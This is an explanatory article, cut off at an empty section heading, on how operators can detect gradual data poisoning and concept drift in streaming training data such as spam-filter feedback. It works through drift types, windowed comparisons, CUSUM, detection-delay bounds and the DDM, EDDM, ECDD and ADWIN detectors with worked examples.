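# Detecting gradual data poisoning and distribution drift in streaming training data

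## Data streams, drift and poisoning

Some machine-learning models learn from a fixed set of examples before they are used, but many in daily use keep training for as long as they run. Spam filters, fraud detectors and recommender systems need new examples because spammers, fraudsters and shoppers change their habits. Examples that arrive in order over time form a *data stream*, which the operator uses for prediction, further training, or both. Researchers call a change in the stream's statistical make-up *concept drift*. Drift often has innocent causes, but sometimes an attacker causes it by inserting or altering training data to damage or steer the model, which is *data poisoning*. Drift detection means noticing such changes from the data, ideally before the model becomes badly inaccurate. It is hardest when the change comes in steps too small to stand out in any one day's data.

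### A spam filter that learns from its users

Spam filtering is a familiar example. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, describes user feedback as key to Google's filters, which learn when people mark a message as spam or show that they want a sender's mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied a smaller case, an organisation that runs one filter, SpamBayes, for all its staff and retrains it periodically, say every week, on all the mail they have received. Each message is an input, and "spam" or "legitimate" is its label. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message to classify it.

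Training data can drift when spammers change their tools. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied one such change with the email-security company Barracuda in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. The data ran from February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers could not know for certain who or what had written a given email, so they treated mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written and used it to measure how often their detectors were wrong. After the release, the machine-written share climbed steadily, reaching 51% of spam by April 2025. The newer messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. A filter that had learned to treat clumsy English as a sign of spam would have lost a little of that evidence each month, perhaps without failing noticeably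 in any single week. Spammers may well have hoped that better prose would get past filters, but this shift could happen without anyone tampering with training data.

Some changes in a data stream are deliberate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw the Gmail filter off by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The mail itself need not change in such an attack, because the spammers target the labels, hoping to shift the learned boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour. A more patient campaign would submit false reports at a low rate, and each weekly retraining would shift the filter slightly.

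### What changes: the inputs, the labels, or both

Write X for an input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of message and label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how common each kind of message is, and P(Y|X) is how likely a message of a given kind is to be spam. Researchers call the joint distribution P(X, Y) at a given moment the *concept*, and concept drift is any change in it between two moments.

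*Real drift* changes P(Y|X), the relation of labels to inputs. *Virtual drift* changes only P(X), the distribution of inputs. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the same subjects remain relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on dwellings no longer are, so the drift is real even if the site publishes exactly what it did before.

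That second case is hard to detect without labels. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes two products in equal quantity, each with a 10% defect rate, and then improves one of them so that its rate falls to 5%. The product mix stays the same, so someone who watched only which products came off the line would not notice the change.

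P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 messages are spam, and 400 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam messages are in polished English. A polished message then has an 11% chance of being spam. If spammers improve their prose until 250 of their messages are polished, P(X) changes because the polished share of all mail rises from 45% to 65%. P(Y|X) also changes, because the chance that a polished message is spam rises to 38%. Webb and colleagues allow for this by counting any change in P(X) as virtual drift and calling it "pure" when P(Y|X) stays the same. The stricter sense is more useful for judging detectors, so virtual drift below always means a change in P(X) alone.

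False "not spam" reports change the recorded relation between messages and labels, while the true relation stays the same. The training procedure has access only to the recorded relation, so the attack looks like real drift in the training data, as though people had started to want this mail.

### How it changes: sudden, gradual, incremental

Drifts also differ in how quickly they happen. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift by the positions in the stream where it starts and where it is complete. In a *sudden* drift the two positions coincide, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently.

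In a *gradual* drift, old and new data mix for a while and the new grow more frequent. With D0 for the old distribution and D1 for the new one, the stream during the transition follows

P(X,Y) = (1 − a) D0 + a D1

where a is 0 before the drift, rises while it lasts, and is 1 once it is over. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, puts the same thing as a weighted coin toss: each arriving example comes from the new distribution with probability a and from the old one otherwise. The spam figures fit this form quite well. If D0 is human-written spam and D1 machine-written spam, a stood at about 0.51 in April 2025. Researchers who build artificial streams often make a follow a smooth S-shaped curve, though Read points out that real drift need be neither smooth nor steadily rising.

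An *incremental* drift passes through intermediate states. In Read's formulation, the concept's parameters shift by a small amount at each time step, which moves a classifier's ideal boundary across the feature space. A sensor that slowly wears out produces this kind of drift.

Gradual and incremental drift produce different distributions midway through the change. Suppose a sensor's readings shift from about 20 to about 30. Halfway through a gradual drift, half the readings are near 20 and half are near 30, with hardly any at 25. Halfway through an incremental drift, nearly all of them are near 25. The average is 25 in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only the average cannot distinguish them, but one that tracks the shape of the distribution can.

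The literature does not use "gradual" and "incremental" consistently. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, give the mixture formula for "incremental" drift and the coin toss for "gradual" drift, although the two describe the same stream if each example gets its own independent, uniform random draw. Webb and colleagues call the mixture "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any transition made up of small enough steps. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of detectors, adds "evolutionary" as a synonym for gradual and "stepwise" for incremental. *Slow change* is a convenient term for both, since they are hard to detect for much the same reason: the difference between consecutive batches is small compared with ordinary variation.

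### Poisoning, noise, outliers and evasion

Streams contain plenty of bad data that nobody planted, including noise from annotators' mistakes and instrument errors. An outlier is a single example that does not fit the current concept, and Gama and colleagues say that a model should not adapt to it. Webb and colleagues distinguish an outlier from a "blip", a short run of examples from a different concept, such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday. Poisoning is deliberate. Korycki and Krawczyk stress that the attacker designs the data to harm the model while avoiding easy detection, either as scattered corrupted records or as a coherent false concept. A filter for noise or outliers may therefore miss it.

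The proportion of poisoned records is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows what the records contain and how the model uses them. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the spam filter SpamBayes so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The attack needed no false labels, because the messages were spam and the filter trained on them as spam. However, a message count of about 1% understates how much text the attack added. At 2% of the mail, one version contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset. *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, found far milder effects. Its detector learns partly from spam reports that people post on social networks, and false reports about randomly chosen harmless messages cut its recall, the share of real spam it catches,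 by at most 1.60%.

Unlike poisoning, evasion leaves the training data alone. The attacker alters an input at prediction time so that the existing model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might add innocent words to an advertisement to get it into the inbox. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard taxonomy of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy takes account of the stage of a model's life at which an attack occurs and treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes.

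In a stream the separation does not last. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) notes that mail from known spammers counts as ground truth when a filter is updated, which gives spammers a way into its training data. The scoring rule in SpamBayes shows what follows. Before smoothing, a word's spam score is

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word found in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail scores 0.09, strong evidence that a message is harmless. If spammers take to padding their messages with ordinary words until 20% of spam contains it too, the next retraining raises the score to 0.5, and the word is no longer evidence of anything. Honest mail that relied on it is now more likely to end up in the spam folder. If instead the padded messages slip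 through and enter the training set as legitimate, the error runs the other way and the words typical of spam start to look respectable.

Retraining can turn evasion into poisoning, but refusing to retrain is no solution because retraining also counters evasion. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, describes how a filter learns the wrong associations from padded messages, but it also cites experiments by Lowd and Meek in which frequent retraining made padding less effective.

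### Why labels are hard to come by

Gama and colleagues describe learning from a stream as a loop. The model predicts a label, the true label arrives later and shows whether the prediction was right, and the operator may then use the example to update the model. The second step is the weak one because the true label may arrive late or never. Nelson and colleagues observe that typical users rarely, if ever, open the spam folder, so the model may never receive the correct label for a legitimate message that lands there. Cerqueira and colleagues consider it impractical to monitor a model's performance directly when labels take a long time to arrive, and operators then turn to indirect signs such as the distribution of the inputs or of the model's predictions.

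Experts can supply labels, but their time costs money, so operators usually ask them only about the examples likely to teach the model most. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that poisoned examples can look like these because they seem to come from a new concept. Even if an expert recognises every poisoned example, checking them uses up the budget. Labels from the public may be false, as the Gmail reports were. If an operator computes an error rate from false labels, it partly measures how well the model agrees with the attacker.

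### What a detector reports

A drift detector compares new data with old. The old data, or a summary of them, form the *reference*, which the detector treats as normal. The new data are usually a *window*, a set of consecutive examples from which the detector computes a statistic. For example, an operator might use the share of mail that the filter marked as spam in January as the reference, and compare it with the share in a window of the latest 1,000 messages.

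Many drift detectors have two levels of output, a warning and an alarm. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) describes a warning as a sign that drift may be coming and an alarm as a signal that it has occurred. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common arrangement in which a warning makes the system start storing recent examples and training a new model on them in the background, and an alarm makes it replace the old model with the new one.

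*Detection delay* is the number of examples between the start of a change and the alarm. If a change begins at message 10,000 and the alarm comes at message 14,000, the delay is 4,000. A detector that waits for more data is generally more accurate but slower, and according to Cerqueira and colleagues, the right balance depends on the application. Their benchmark counts an alarm as correct if it comes during a drift or within a set number of examples after the drift ends. This rule is reasonable for natural drift but generous for slow poisoning, because an alarm near the end of the transition would count as a success even though the model had trained on poisoned data for most of it. The benchmark also reports delay separately, and for poisoning that figure deserves at least as much attention as the success rate.

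A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no change that matters for the stated purpose has occurred, so the same alarm can be correct for one operator and false for another. For example, an alarm triggered by polished, machine-written spam is correct if the aim is to keep the spam filter accurate, but false if the aim is to catch people tampering with the training data.

A drift alarm shows that the data has changed, but not why. Korycki and Krawczyk criticise existing detectors for measuring how far two distributions differ without examining the content of the new data, which leaves them unable to tell a planted drift from a genuine one. The standard response to an alarm is to retrain on the most recent examples, which is right if the drift is genuine but helps the attacker if it is planted. Read argues for models that adapt continuously and need no detector, and reports that they achieve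 good accuracy with little computation, but these models are also vulnerable because they follow false labels as readily as true ones.

Korycki and Krawczyk suggest, as a rule of thumb, that genuine drift should become more common as the stream goes on, while attacks may come periodically and usually make up a small part of the data. The separate bursts of false reports at Gmail fit that description of attacks. An attack that slowly and steadily raised the share of poisoned examples would not, because the stream would follow the same mixture formula as natural gradual drift, with the same rising a.

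## Why small, slow changes are hard to detect

Suppose the operator of a spam filter scores every incoming message for how formal its language is. The scores vary from one message to the next with a standard deviation of s, while their average rises by a much smaller amount d with each message. The operator can't detect this rise from a single message and has to average over many. The number needed depends on which messages the operator compares.

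### Neighbouring windows

Most drift detectors compare data from two windows, according to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. A simple version sets the latest n messages against the n before them. Each message in the newer window arrived n places later than its counterpart in the older one, so the two averages should differ by nd. If the scores are independent, the average of n of them has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). Measured in standard errors, the expected difference is

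z = nd / (s√(2/n)) = n^1.5 d / (s√2)

If d = 0.0001s, the average moves by one standard deviation over 10,000 messages. Comparing neighbouring windows of 100 messages gives a z of about 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. Windows of 1,000 give 2.2, and the operator needs windows of about 1,200 to reach 3, a common alarm threshold. Waiting does not help if the windows are too short. After 10,000 messages the average has moved by one standard deviation, but two neighbouring windows of 100 still differ by only 0.01s, the same as near the start.

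Long windows are slower to register a sudden change. If the average jumps by one standard deviation, the expected difference between the averages of two 100-message windows passes 3 standard errors after about 42 messages, while 10,000-message windows need about 420. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) also note that small windows react quickly, while large ones are more stable and are needed for slow drift. They show that the result also depends on where the windows are split. In their example, the average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the period in the middle gives two windows whose averages are only about 5 apart, half the true difference between start and end. Moving the split towards one end gives a better estimate of the average at that end and a worse one at the other. This is part of their argument that drift detection is an ill-posed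 problem.

### A reference that stays put

The operator can instead keep a sample from before the change and compare every new window with it, so that the measured difference grows as the drift continues. After t messages of steady drift, the average of the latest n messages is (t − n/2)d above the old level. If the reference sample is large enough that its own error is negligible, the standard error of the difference is s/√n. Windows of 100 were useless when compared with their neighbours, but compared with the fixed reference they show a difference of 3 standard errors after about 3,050 messages. Windows of 1,000 do so after about 1,450.

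A fixed reference also helps after the drift stops, because the new data still differs from it. Two neighbouring windows match again once both lie beyond the transition, so a detector that compares them can no longer detect a change it missed while it was happening.

The fixed reference also has drawbacks. An average of 1,000 old messages has a standard error of about 0.03s, as much as the example's drift adds in 300 messages, and collecting more new data does not reduce that error. Harmless changes also accumulate, so if the stream has any natural drift, the alarm will eventually sound even if nobody has tampered with the data. Updating the reference as new data arrives avoids this problem, but poisoned data may then become part of the reference.

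### Where the poison falls

An average over the whole stream is often the wrong thing to watch, because poisoning may touch only a small part of it. Suppose the poisoned messages all fall in one region of the feature space, such as the messages that contain a particular word. A share q of clean messages falls there too, and the poisoning raises the region's share of the stream from q to q + e. Among n messages the poisoning adds about ne to the count in that region, while chance moves the count up or down by about √(nq(1 − q)). For the excess to stand out by z standard deviations, n must be roughly

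n = z² q(1 − q) / e²

Suppose the attacker inserts one message in a thousand, so e is 0.001, and let z be 3. If the region normally holds a tenth of all mail, the operator needs about 810,000 messages to detect the poisoning, which adds 810 to an expected count of 81,000. If the region normally holds a thousandth of all mail, about 9,000 messages are enough, because the same rate of poisoning adds 9 to an expected count of 9.

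The normal approximation is inaccurate for counts as small as 9. Chance alone would double such a count about once in 190 windows, not once in 740 as the approximation implies. A more serious difficulty is that the operator seldom knows which region to watch. If the operator splits the stream into 1,000 equal regions and watches them all, each region needs a much stricter threshold to prevent constant false alarms. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at one in 740 windows raises the number of messages needed from 9,000 to about 30,000. The broad region still needs 27 times as many, even if the operator knows in advance that it is the right one to watch.

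Choosing where to look therefore matters more than choosing the test. The calculation assumes that all the poison lands in one of the small regions. If it were spread over a hundred, each would receive a hundredth of the excess and its count would barely change. The formula also assumes that messages are independent. If mail arrives in bursts of ten near-identical copies, each burst provides about as much evidence as a single message, and every figure above grows tenfold.

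### Testing again and again

Because a stream has no natural end, a detector has to keep testing, and large differences will eventually appear by chance. When nothing has changed, a difference of more than 3 standard errors in either direction turns up about once in 370 tests. An operator who ran one independent test an hour would get a false alarm roughly every fifteen days. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 standard errors, the most that windows of 1,000 could be expected to reach in the first example, would shorten that to less than two days.

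Engineers describe a detector by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before it raises an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and short after a change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that a simpler measure, the probability of a false alarm, is not well defined when the time of the change is fixed but unknown. The usual substitute is the average time to a false alarm, or its reciprocal, the *false-alarm rate*.

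A stricter threshold lengthens both the average time between false alarms and the average time it takes to detect a real change. To reduce false alarms without slowing detection, the operator must either give each test more data or carry evidence over from one test to the next.

### Adding up weak evidence

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, does this with a single running total. Let y be an observation's distance above its normal level, in standard deviations. After each observation the detector computes

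C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to catch. While nothing has changed, y averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After a shift larger than k the total tends to climb. A run of observations that are all slightly high can therefore trigger an alarm even if none of them is remarkable.

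The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a CUSUM example with k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5. The first seven observations come from a process with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the next eight come after the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the fifteen is more than 3 standard deviations from 50, so a *Shewhart chart*, which judges each observation by itself, gives no alarm. The CUSUM total is 0.14 after the seventh observation, then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, crossing the threshold at the twelfth observation, the fifth after the change.

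On average, CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the Shewhart chart, but it loses this advantage for large shifts. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the chapter reports that the Shewhart chart takes an average of 155 observations to signal and CUSUM takes 38. For a shift of three standard deviations, the averages are 2.0 and 2.6. CUSUM also has fewer false alarms, averaging one in 465 observations compared with one in 370 for the Shewhart chart.

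The general form of CUSUM works for any kind of data. It replaces y − k with the logarithm of f1(x)/f0(x), where f0(x) and f1(x) are the probabilities of the observation x under the old and new distributions. The total rises when an observation is more likely under the new distribution and falls when it is more likely under the old one. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this is equivalent to trying every possible starting point for the change and keeping the one that fits best, so in effect the window length does not have to be set in advance.

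In one example, the data shift by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change far too small to see in a plot. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay comes from a single lucky run, and the average delay at a threshold of 2 should be nearer 200.

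The Page-Hinkley test, common in software for data streams, can be used when the normal level is unknown. It compares each observation with the average of everything seen so far. During a slow drift, that average shifts along with the data, which makes the measured difference smaller and the drift harder to detect.

### How fast a detector can be

The theory of quickest change detection asks how short the delay can be for a given false-alarm rate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory of the worst case, published in 1971. Lorden considered the average delay under the least favourable starting point and the least favourable data before it. If α is the permitted number of false alarms per observation, then as α becomes small no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

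|log α| / D

where log is the natural logarithm and D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old one. D is the average amount by which one observation from the new distribution raises the CUSUM total. CUSUM reaches the bound in the limit, and later work showed that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds fairly little to it. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, D, the divergence between the old and new distributions, is δ²/2. If δ is 0.1, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 460 observations to the delay, however rare they already are. Small shifts take longer to detect because the delay is inversely proportional to D, so halving the shift makes that addition four times as large.

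In the poisoned-share example, D also shows that an increase of 0.1 percentage points is easier to detect in a region with a smaller share. D is about 0.0000055 when poisoning raises the share from 10% to 10.1%, but about 0.00039 when it raises the share from 0.1% to 0.2%, so each message carries about 70 times as much evidence in the second case. A better test can use more of the available evidence, but increasing D requires measuring something different.

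Lorden's formula assumes that the distribution changes once and then stays put. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend it to changes that keep developing, such as a growing wave of infections. They add up the divergence of each successive observation, and the shortest possible delay is approximately the time that this sum takes to reach |log α|. In a steady drift of d per observation, the shift after i observations is id, so observation i contributes i²d²/(2s²). The sum after n observations is about n³d²/(6s²), which gives

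delay ≈ (6s² |log α| / d²)^(1/3)

With d = 0.0001s and one false alarm per 10,000 observations, this comes to about 1,770 observations. Allowing only one false alarm per million raises it to about 2,020.

The formula also implies that if an attacker makes the drift ten times slower, the delay is 4.6 times longer. The average has then moved only about half as far when the alarm comes. But the model has trained on shifted data for much longer, so the shift summed over all those examples is about twice as large. Slower drift therefore helps the attacker if damage depends on the total amount of bad data, but not if it depends on how far the stream has moved by the time of the alarm.

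These results assume independent observations and a known normal distribution, and the basic version also assumes that the detector's designer knows how the change will unfold. For an unknown rate of change, Liang and colleagues give a version that tries a range of possible rates and does as well as the basic version in the limit. This version can't rely on a single running total, because a new observation can make an earlier starting point the best fit again, so it has to keep a window of past data at least as long as the expected detection delay. They also note that the theory gives no such guarantee if the stream drifts back towards normal and the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because evidence then accumulates too slowly.

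An ordinary CUSUM detector takes longer to raise an alarm when the data drifts more slowly. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces figures from Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) for a detector with an allowance of k = 0.25 and a false alarm about every 1,730 observations. On average, the alarm comes after 57 observations when the drift is 0.01 standard deviations per observation, and after 345 when it is 0.0005. At the slower rate, detectors with larger allowances take even longer, 412 observations with k = 0.5 and 470 with k = 0.75, because the running total cannot start climbing steadily until the shift exceeds k.

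Shewhart charts take even longer than CUSUM charts to detect slow drift. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* reproduces results from Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991) in which a Shewhart chart takes 96 observations on average to detect a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per observation, while CUSUM takes 57. When the drift is a full standard deviation per observation, the Shewhart chart is faster, taking 3.4 observations to CUSUM's 4.6.

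Some of these averages make detectors look better than they are, because they count false alarms that happen to occur during a drift. Gan's 1992 results, which Knoth also lists, include an average run of 475 observations before an alarm for a drift of 0.0001, the rate in the first example here. By observation 475, the mean of the data has moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By a standard approximation, the same detector would raise a false alarm about every 740 observations if nothing changed, so many of its early alarms are due to chance. Small constant shifts raise the same problem. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* gives figures from Lucas and Crosier (1982) for a detector that takes an average of 74 observations to raise an alarm after a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The same detector raises an alarm after an average of 168 observations when nothing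 has changed, so an alarm from it is weak evidence of drift.

### Changes that no amount of data reveals

More data makes all the changes above easier to find. Hinder and colleagues ask which changes a detector would miss even with unlimited data, purely because of the windows it compares. They assume the detector's measure of difference is zero only when the two windows have identical distributions.

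Their theorem holds because a window records only an average over time. For any set of possible inputs, let f(t) be the share of the stream that falls in the set at time t. The detector misses the change exactly when, for every such set, f has the same average in both windows of every pair it compares. For two neighbouring windows of length l that slide along the stream, these averages always match exactly when the stream repeats with period l, because each window then holds one complete cycle, wherever the cycle starts. For example, a filter that compares the last seven days with the seven days before will not detect that weekend mail differs from weekday mail.

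The invisible changes depend on the choice of reference:

| What the detector compares with the latest window of length l | Changes it cannot see |
|---|---|
| The window just before it, also of length l | Cycles of period l |
| A fixed reference from the start of the stream | Cycles of period l after the reference period, with the same average as the reference |
| A reference that grows to include all earlier data | Any variation within the initial reference period, followed by a constant level equal to its average |

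A more sensitive test would not help with any of these, because the theorem depends only on the windows. Detectors that test once per batch can also miss a change that starts and ends within a batch.

Hinder and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 examples that switched between two distributions. They slid a 100-example window along each stream and compared it with a reference. The test they used reshuffles the data 2,500 times to estimate how often chance would produce an equally large difference. They recorded the smallest p-value anywhere in the stream, which is the result most favorable to detection, and ran each setting 500 times.

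For a stream with a period of 100 examples, comparing two neighbouring windows gave a smallest p-value of at least 0.27 in 90% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. A fixed reference of 100 examples did no better. A fixed reference of 150 examples detected the variation almost every time, with p-values of 0.00, because it covered one and a half cycles and so had a different average. When the stream varied only during its first 100 examples, neighbouring windows detected the change, but the fixed and growing references missed it. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

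Schemes that miss different changes can be combined, so that a change goes undetected only if every scheme misses it. For example, comparing neighbouring windows of 100 examples misses any cycle that repeats every 100 examples, and comparing windows of 150 misses any that repeats every 150. Running both misses only cycles that repeat every 50. Windows of 100 and 101 would in principle miss no cycles, but a window of 101 contains only one example more than a full cycle of 100, so detecting that cycle would take a great deal of data.

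Some existing detectors check for any kind of change within a single window instead of comparing two windows. Hinder and colleagues note that the theorem's blind spots do not affect these detectors.

An operator can also deliberately choose a window length that keeps the detector from flagging a regular cycle. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, and with one-week windows it mainly found the leak. They also tried windows of six and a half days to check that the difference came from matching the weekly cycle. However, one-week windows would also hide a harmful change that repeats weekly.

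Hiding a change in exact cycles is difficult, and the authors suspect that such streams are numerically unstable, so small deviations could expose them. The steady drift in the first example is detectable in principle. Two neighbouring windows on a ramp always have different averages, so with unlimited data the detector would find the difference at any window length. It misses a ramp only when it has too few examples. More traffic helps, but z grows only with the square root of the number of messages in a window. If ten times as many messages arrive each day while the drift per day stays the same, z for a one-day window rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

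## Detecting drift from labelled errors

If an operator learns the true label of each message soon after the filter classifies it, a detector can monitor the filter's mistakes. It records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. The filter trains on each message only after this check, so it is tested on messages it has not yet learned from. The detector needs only these ones and zeros, so it works with any type of model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of 15 such detectors, calls them the most widely studied and applied.

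The labels can be expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimated the cost of labelling 0.5% of the about 500 million tweets then posted each day. At one dollar per 50 tweets, the work would cost $50,000 a day and keep about 350 people busy.

### DDM and EDDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It assumes that a model's error rate falls as it sees more examples, provided the distribution stays the same, so a significant rise suggests drift. After i examples, let p be the share that the model got wrong. Its standard deviation is

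s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as pmin and smin. It gives a warning when

p + s ≥ pmin + 2smin

and an alarm when

p + s ≥ pmin + 3smin

After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on one artificial stream that they classed as gradual drift. DDM reduced a decision tree's final error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%. A neural network barely improved, from 23.3% to 22.5%, and a simple linear model did slightly worse. The stream consisted of four blocks of 1,000 examples, each with its own circular boundary. Because the concept changed in three steps, the test is weak evidence of how DDM handles a long, smooth drift.

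The Early Drift Detection Method, or EDDM, tracks the number of examples between one mistake and the next. The documentation page scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* gives its purpose as better detection of gradual drift. If d is the average distance between mistakes so far and v is its standard deviation, EDDM computes

(d + 2v) / (dmax + 2vmax)

where dmax and vmax are the highest values so far. It usually warns when this ratio falls below 0.95 and raises an alarm below 0.90. Korycki and Krawczyk note that EDDM reacts better than DDM to slow changes but is less sensitive to sudden ones.

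EDDM is prone to false alarms early in a stream because its fixed ratio, unlike DDM's threshold, does not account for the number of examples. At a steady error rate of 10%, the distance between mistakes averages 10 examples, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. After 30 mistakes, the measured average still has a standard error of 17%, so a 10% drop could easily happen by chance.

### Comparing recent errors with older ones

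DDM and EDDM average over everything since the start of the stream or the last reset. An *exponentially weighted moving average* gives recent errors more weight. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, update it after each example by

Z = (1 − λ) × previous Z + λx

where x is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Their detector, ECDD, compares Z with p, the ordinary average of all errors so far, and raises an alarm when Z exceeds p by more than L standard deviations of Z. For a long stream, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)λ/(2 − λ)).

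The detector adjusts L as its estimate of p changes, to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Interpreting alarms depends on knowing that rate, because five alarms in 500 examples are expected without drift if the detector gives a false one every 100 examples, but suggest drift if it gives one every 5,000. However, one of the published formulas for L seems to contain an error. For an error rate of 10% and one false alarm per 1,000 examples, it gives an L of about 1.9 and so a threshold of 0.29. Any two mistakes in a row would push Z past that threshold, and at this error rate they occur about every 110 examples.

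*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) notes that control-chart users value weighted averages for their sensitivity to small, gradual shifts. That sensitivity depends on λ, the weight given to the newest example. Ross and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which puts 89% of the weight on the latest ten examples. That memory is too short for a rise in the error rate that takes thousands of examples. A smaller λ would help, as would feeding the chart the error rate of a whole batch instead of single mistakes.

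ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not need a fixed memory length. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe a window that grows for as long as its contents are consistent with a constant average. ADWIN considers splits of the window into an older part of n0 examples and a newer part of n1. If the two averages differ by more than ε, it drops the older data. With n = n0 + n1, the threshold is

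ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where m = 1/(1/n0 + 1/n1)

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. If the true average has stayed constant, the chance of a false cut at any step is at most δ. In the paper, m is twice the value given here, but the guarantee follows from the inequality only with the smaller value, which the original description of ADWIN also uses.

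### A slowly rising error rate

Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 examples wrong, and its error rate then rises by one percentage point every 100 examples. To remove chance from the comparison, assume the number of mistakes always equals its expected value.

After 1,000 examples, DDM's running error rate p is 0.100 and its standard deviation s is 0.0095. p + s reaches its minimum about 45 examples later, which sets the warning level at 0.119 and the alarm level at 0.128. The warning comes about 590 examples after the error rate starts rising, and the alarm comes after about 880. At the alarm, the model is wrong 18.8% of the time, but p is only 12.0% because it still includes the first 1,000 examples.

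With δ = 0.01, ADWIN makes its first cut after about 1,690 examples, when the error rate is 26.9%. It cuts because the error rate averages 21.7% over the latest 1,040 examples, compared with 11.3% over the older ones.

The table adds EDDM and two variations on this stream. Each delay is the number of examples from the start of the rise, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Stable examples before the rise | Speed of the rise | EDDM alarm | DDM alarm | ADWIN cut |
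|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point per 100 examples | 650 | 880 | 1,690 |
| 10,000 | 1 point per 100 examples | 2,000 | 1,170 | 1,420 |
| 1,000 | 1 point per 1,000 examples | 3,010 | 4,840 | 9,800 |

A longer stable period slows DDM and EDDM because new mistakes have less effect on an average over the whole history. ADWIN gets faster because it compares the new average with a more precise old one. It is still slower than DDM in all three cases, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the highest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Unlike DDM and EDDM, though, ADWIN has a guarantee about false cuts. A real run would also include false alarms, which would make EDDM's short delays less impressive.

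Detection takes longer when labels are scarce. If the operator could label only one message in ten during the slowest rise, the error rate would climb by one point per 100 labelled messages. With 1,000 labels from before the rise, DDM would need about 880 more labels, which would take 8,800 messages to collect instead of 4,840.

### When errors and drift come apart

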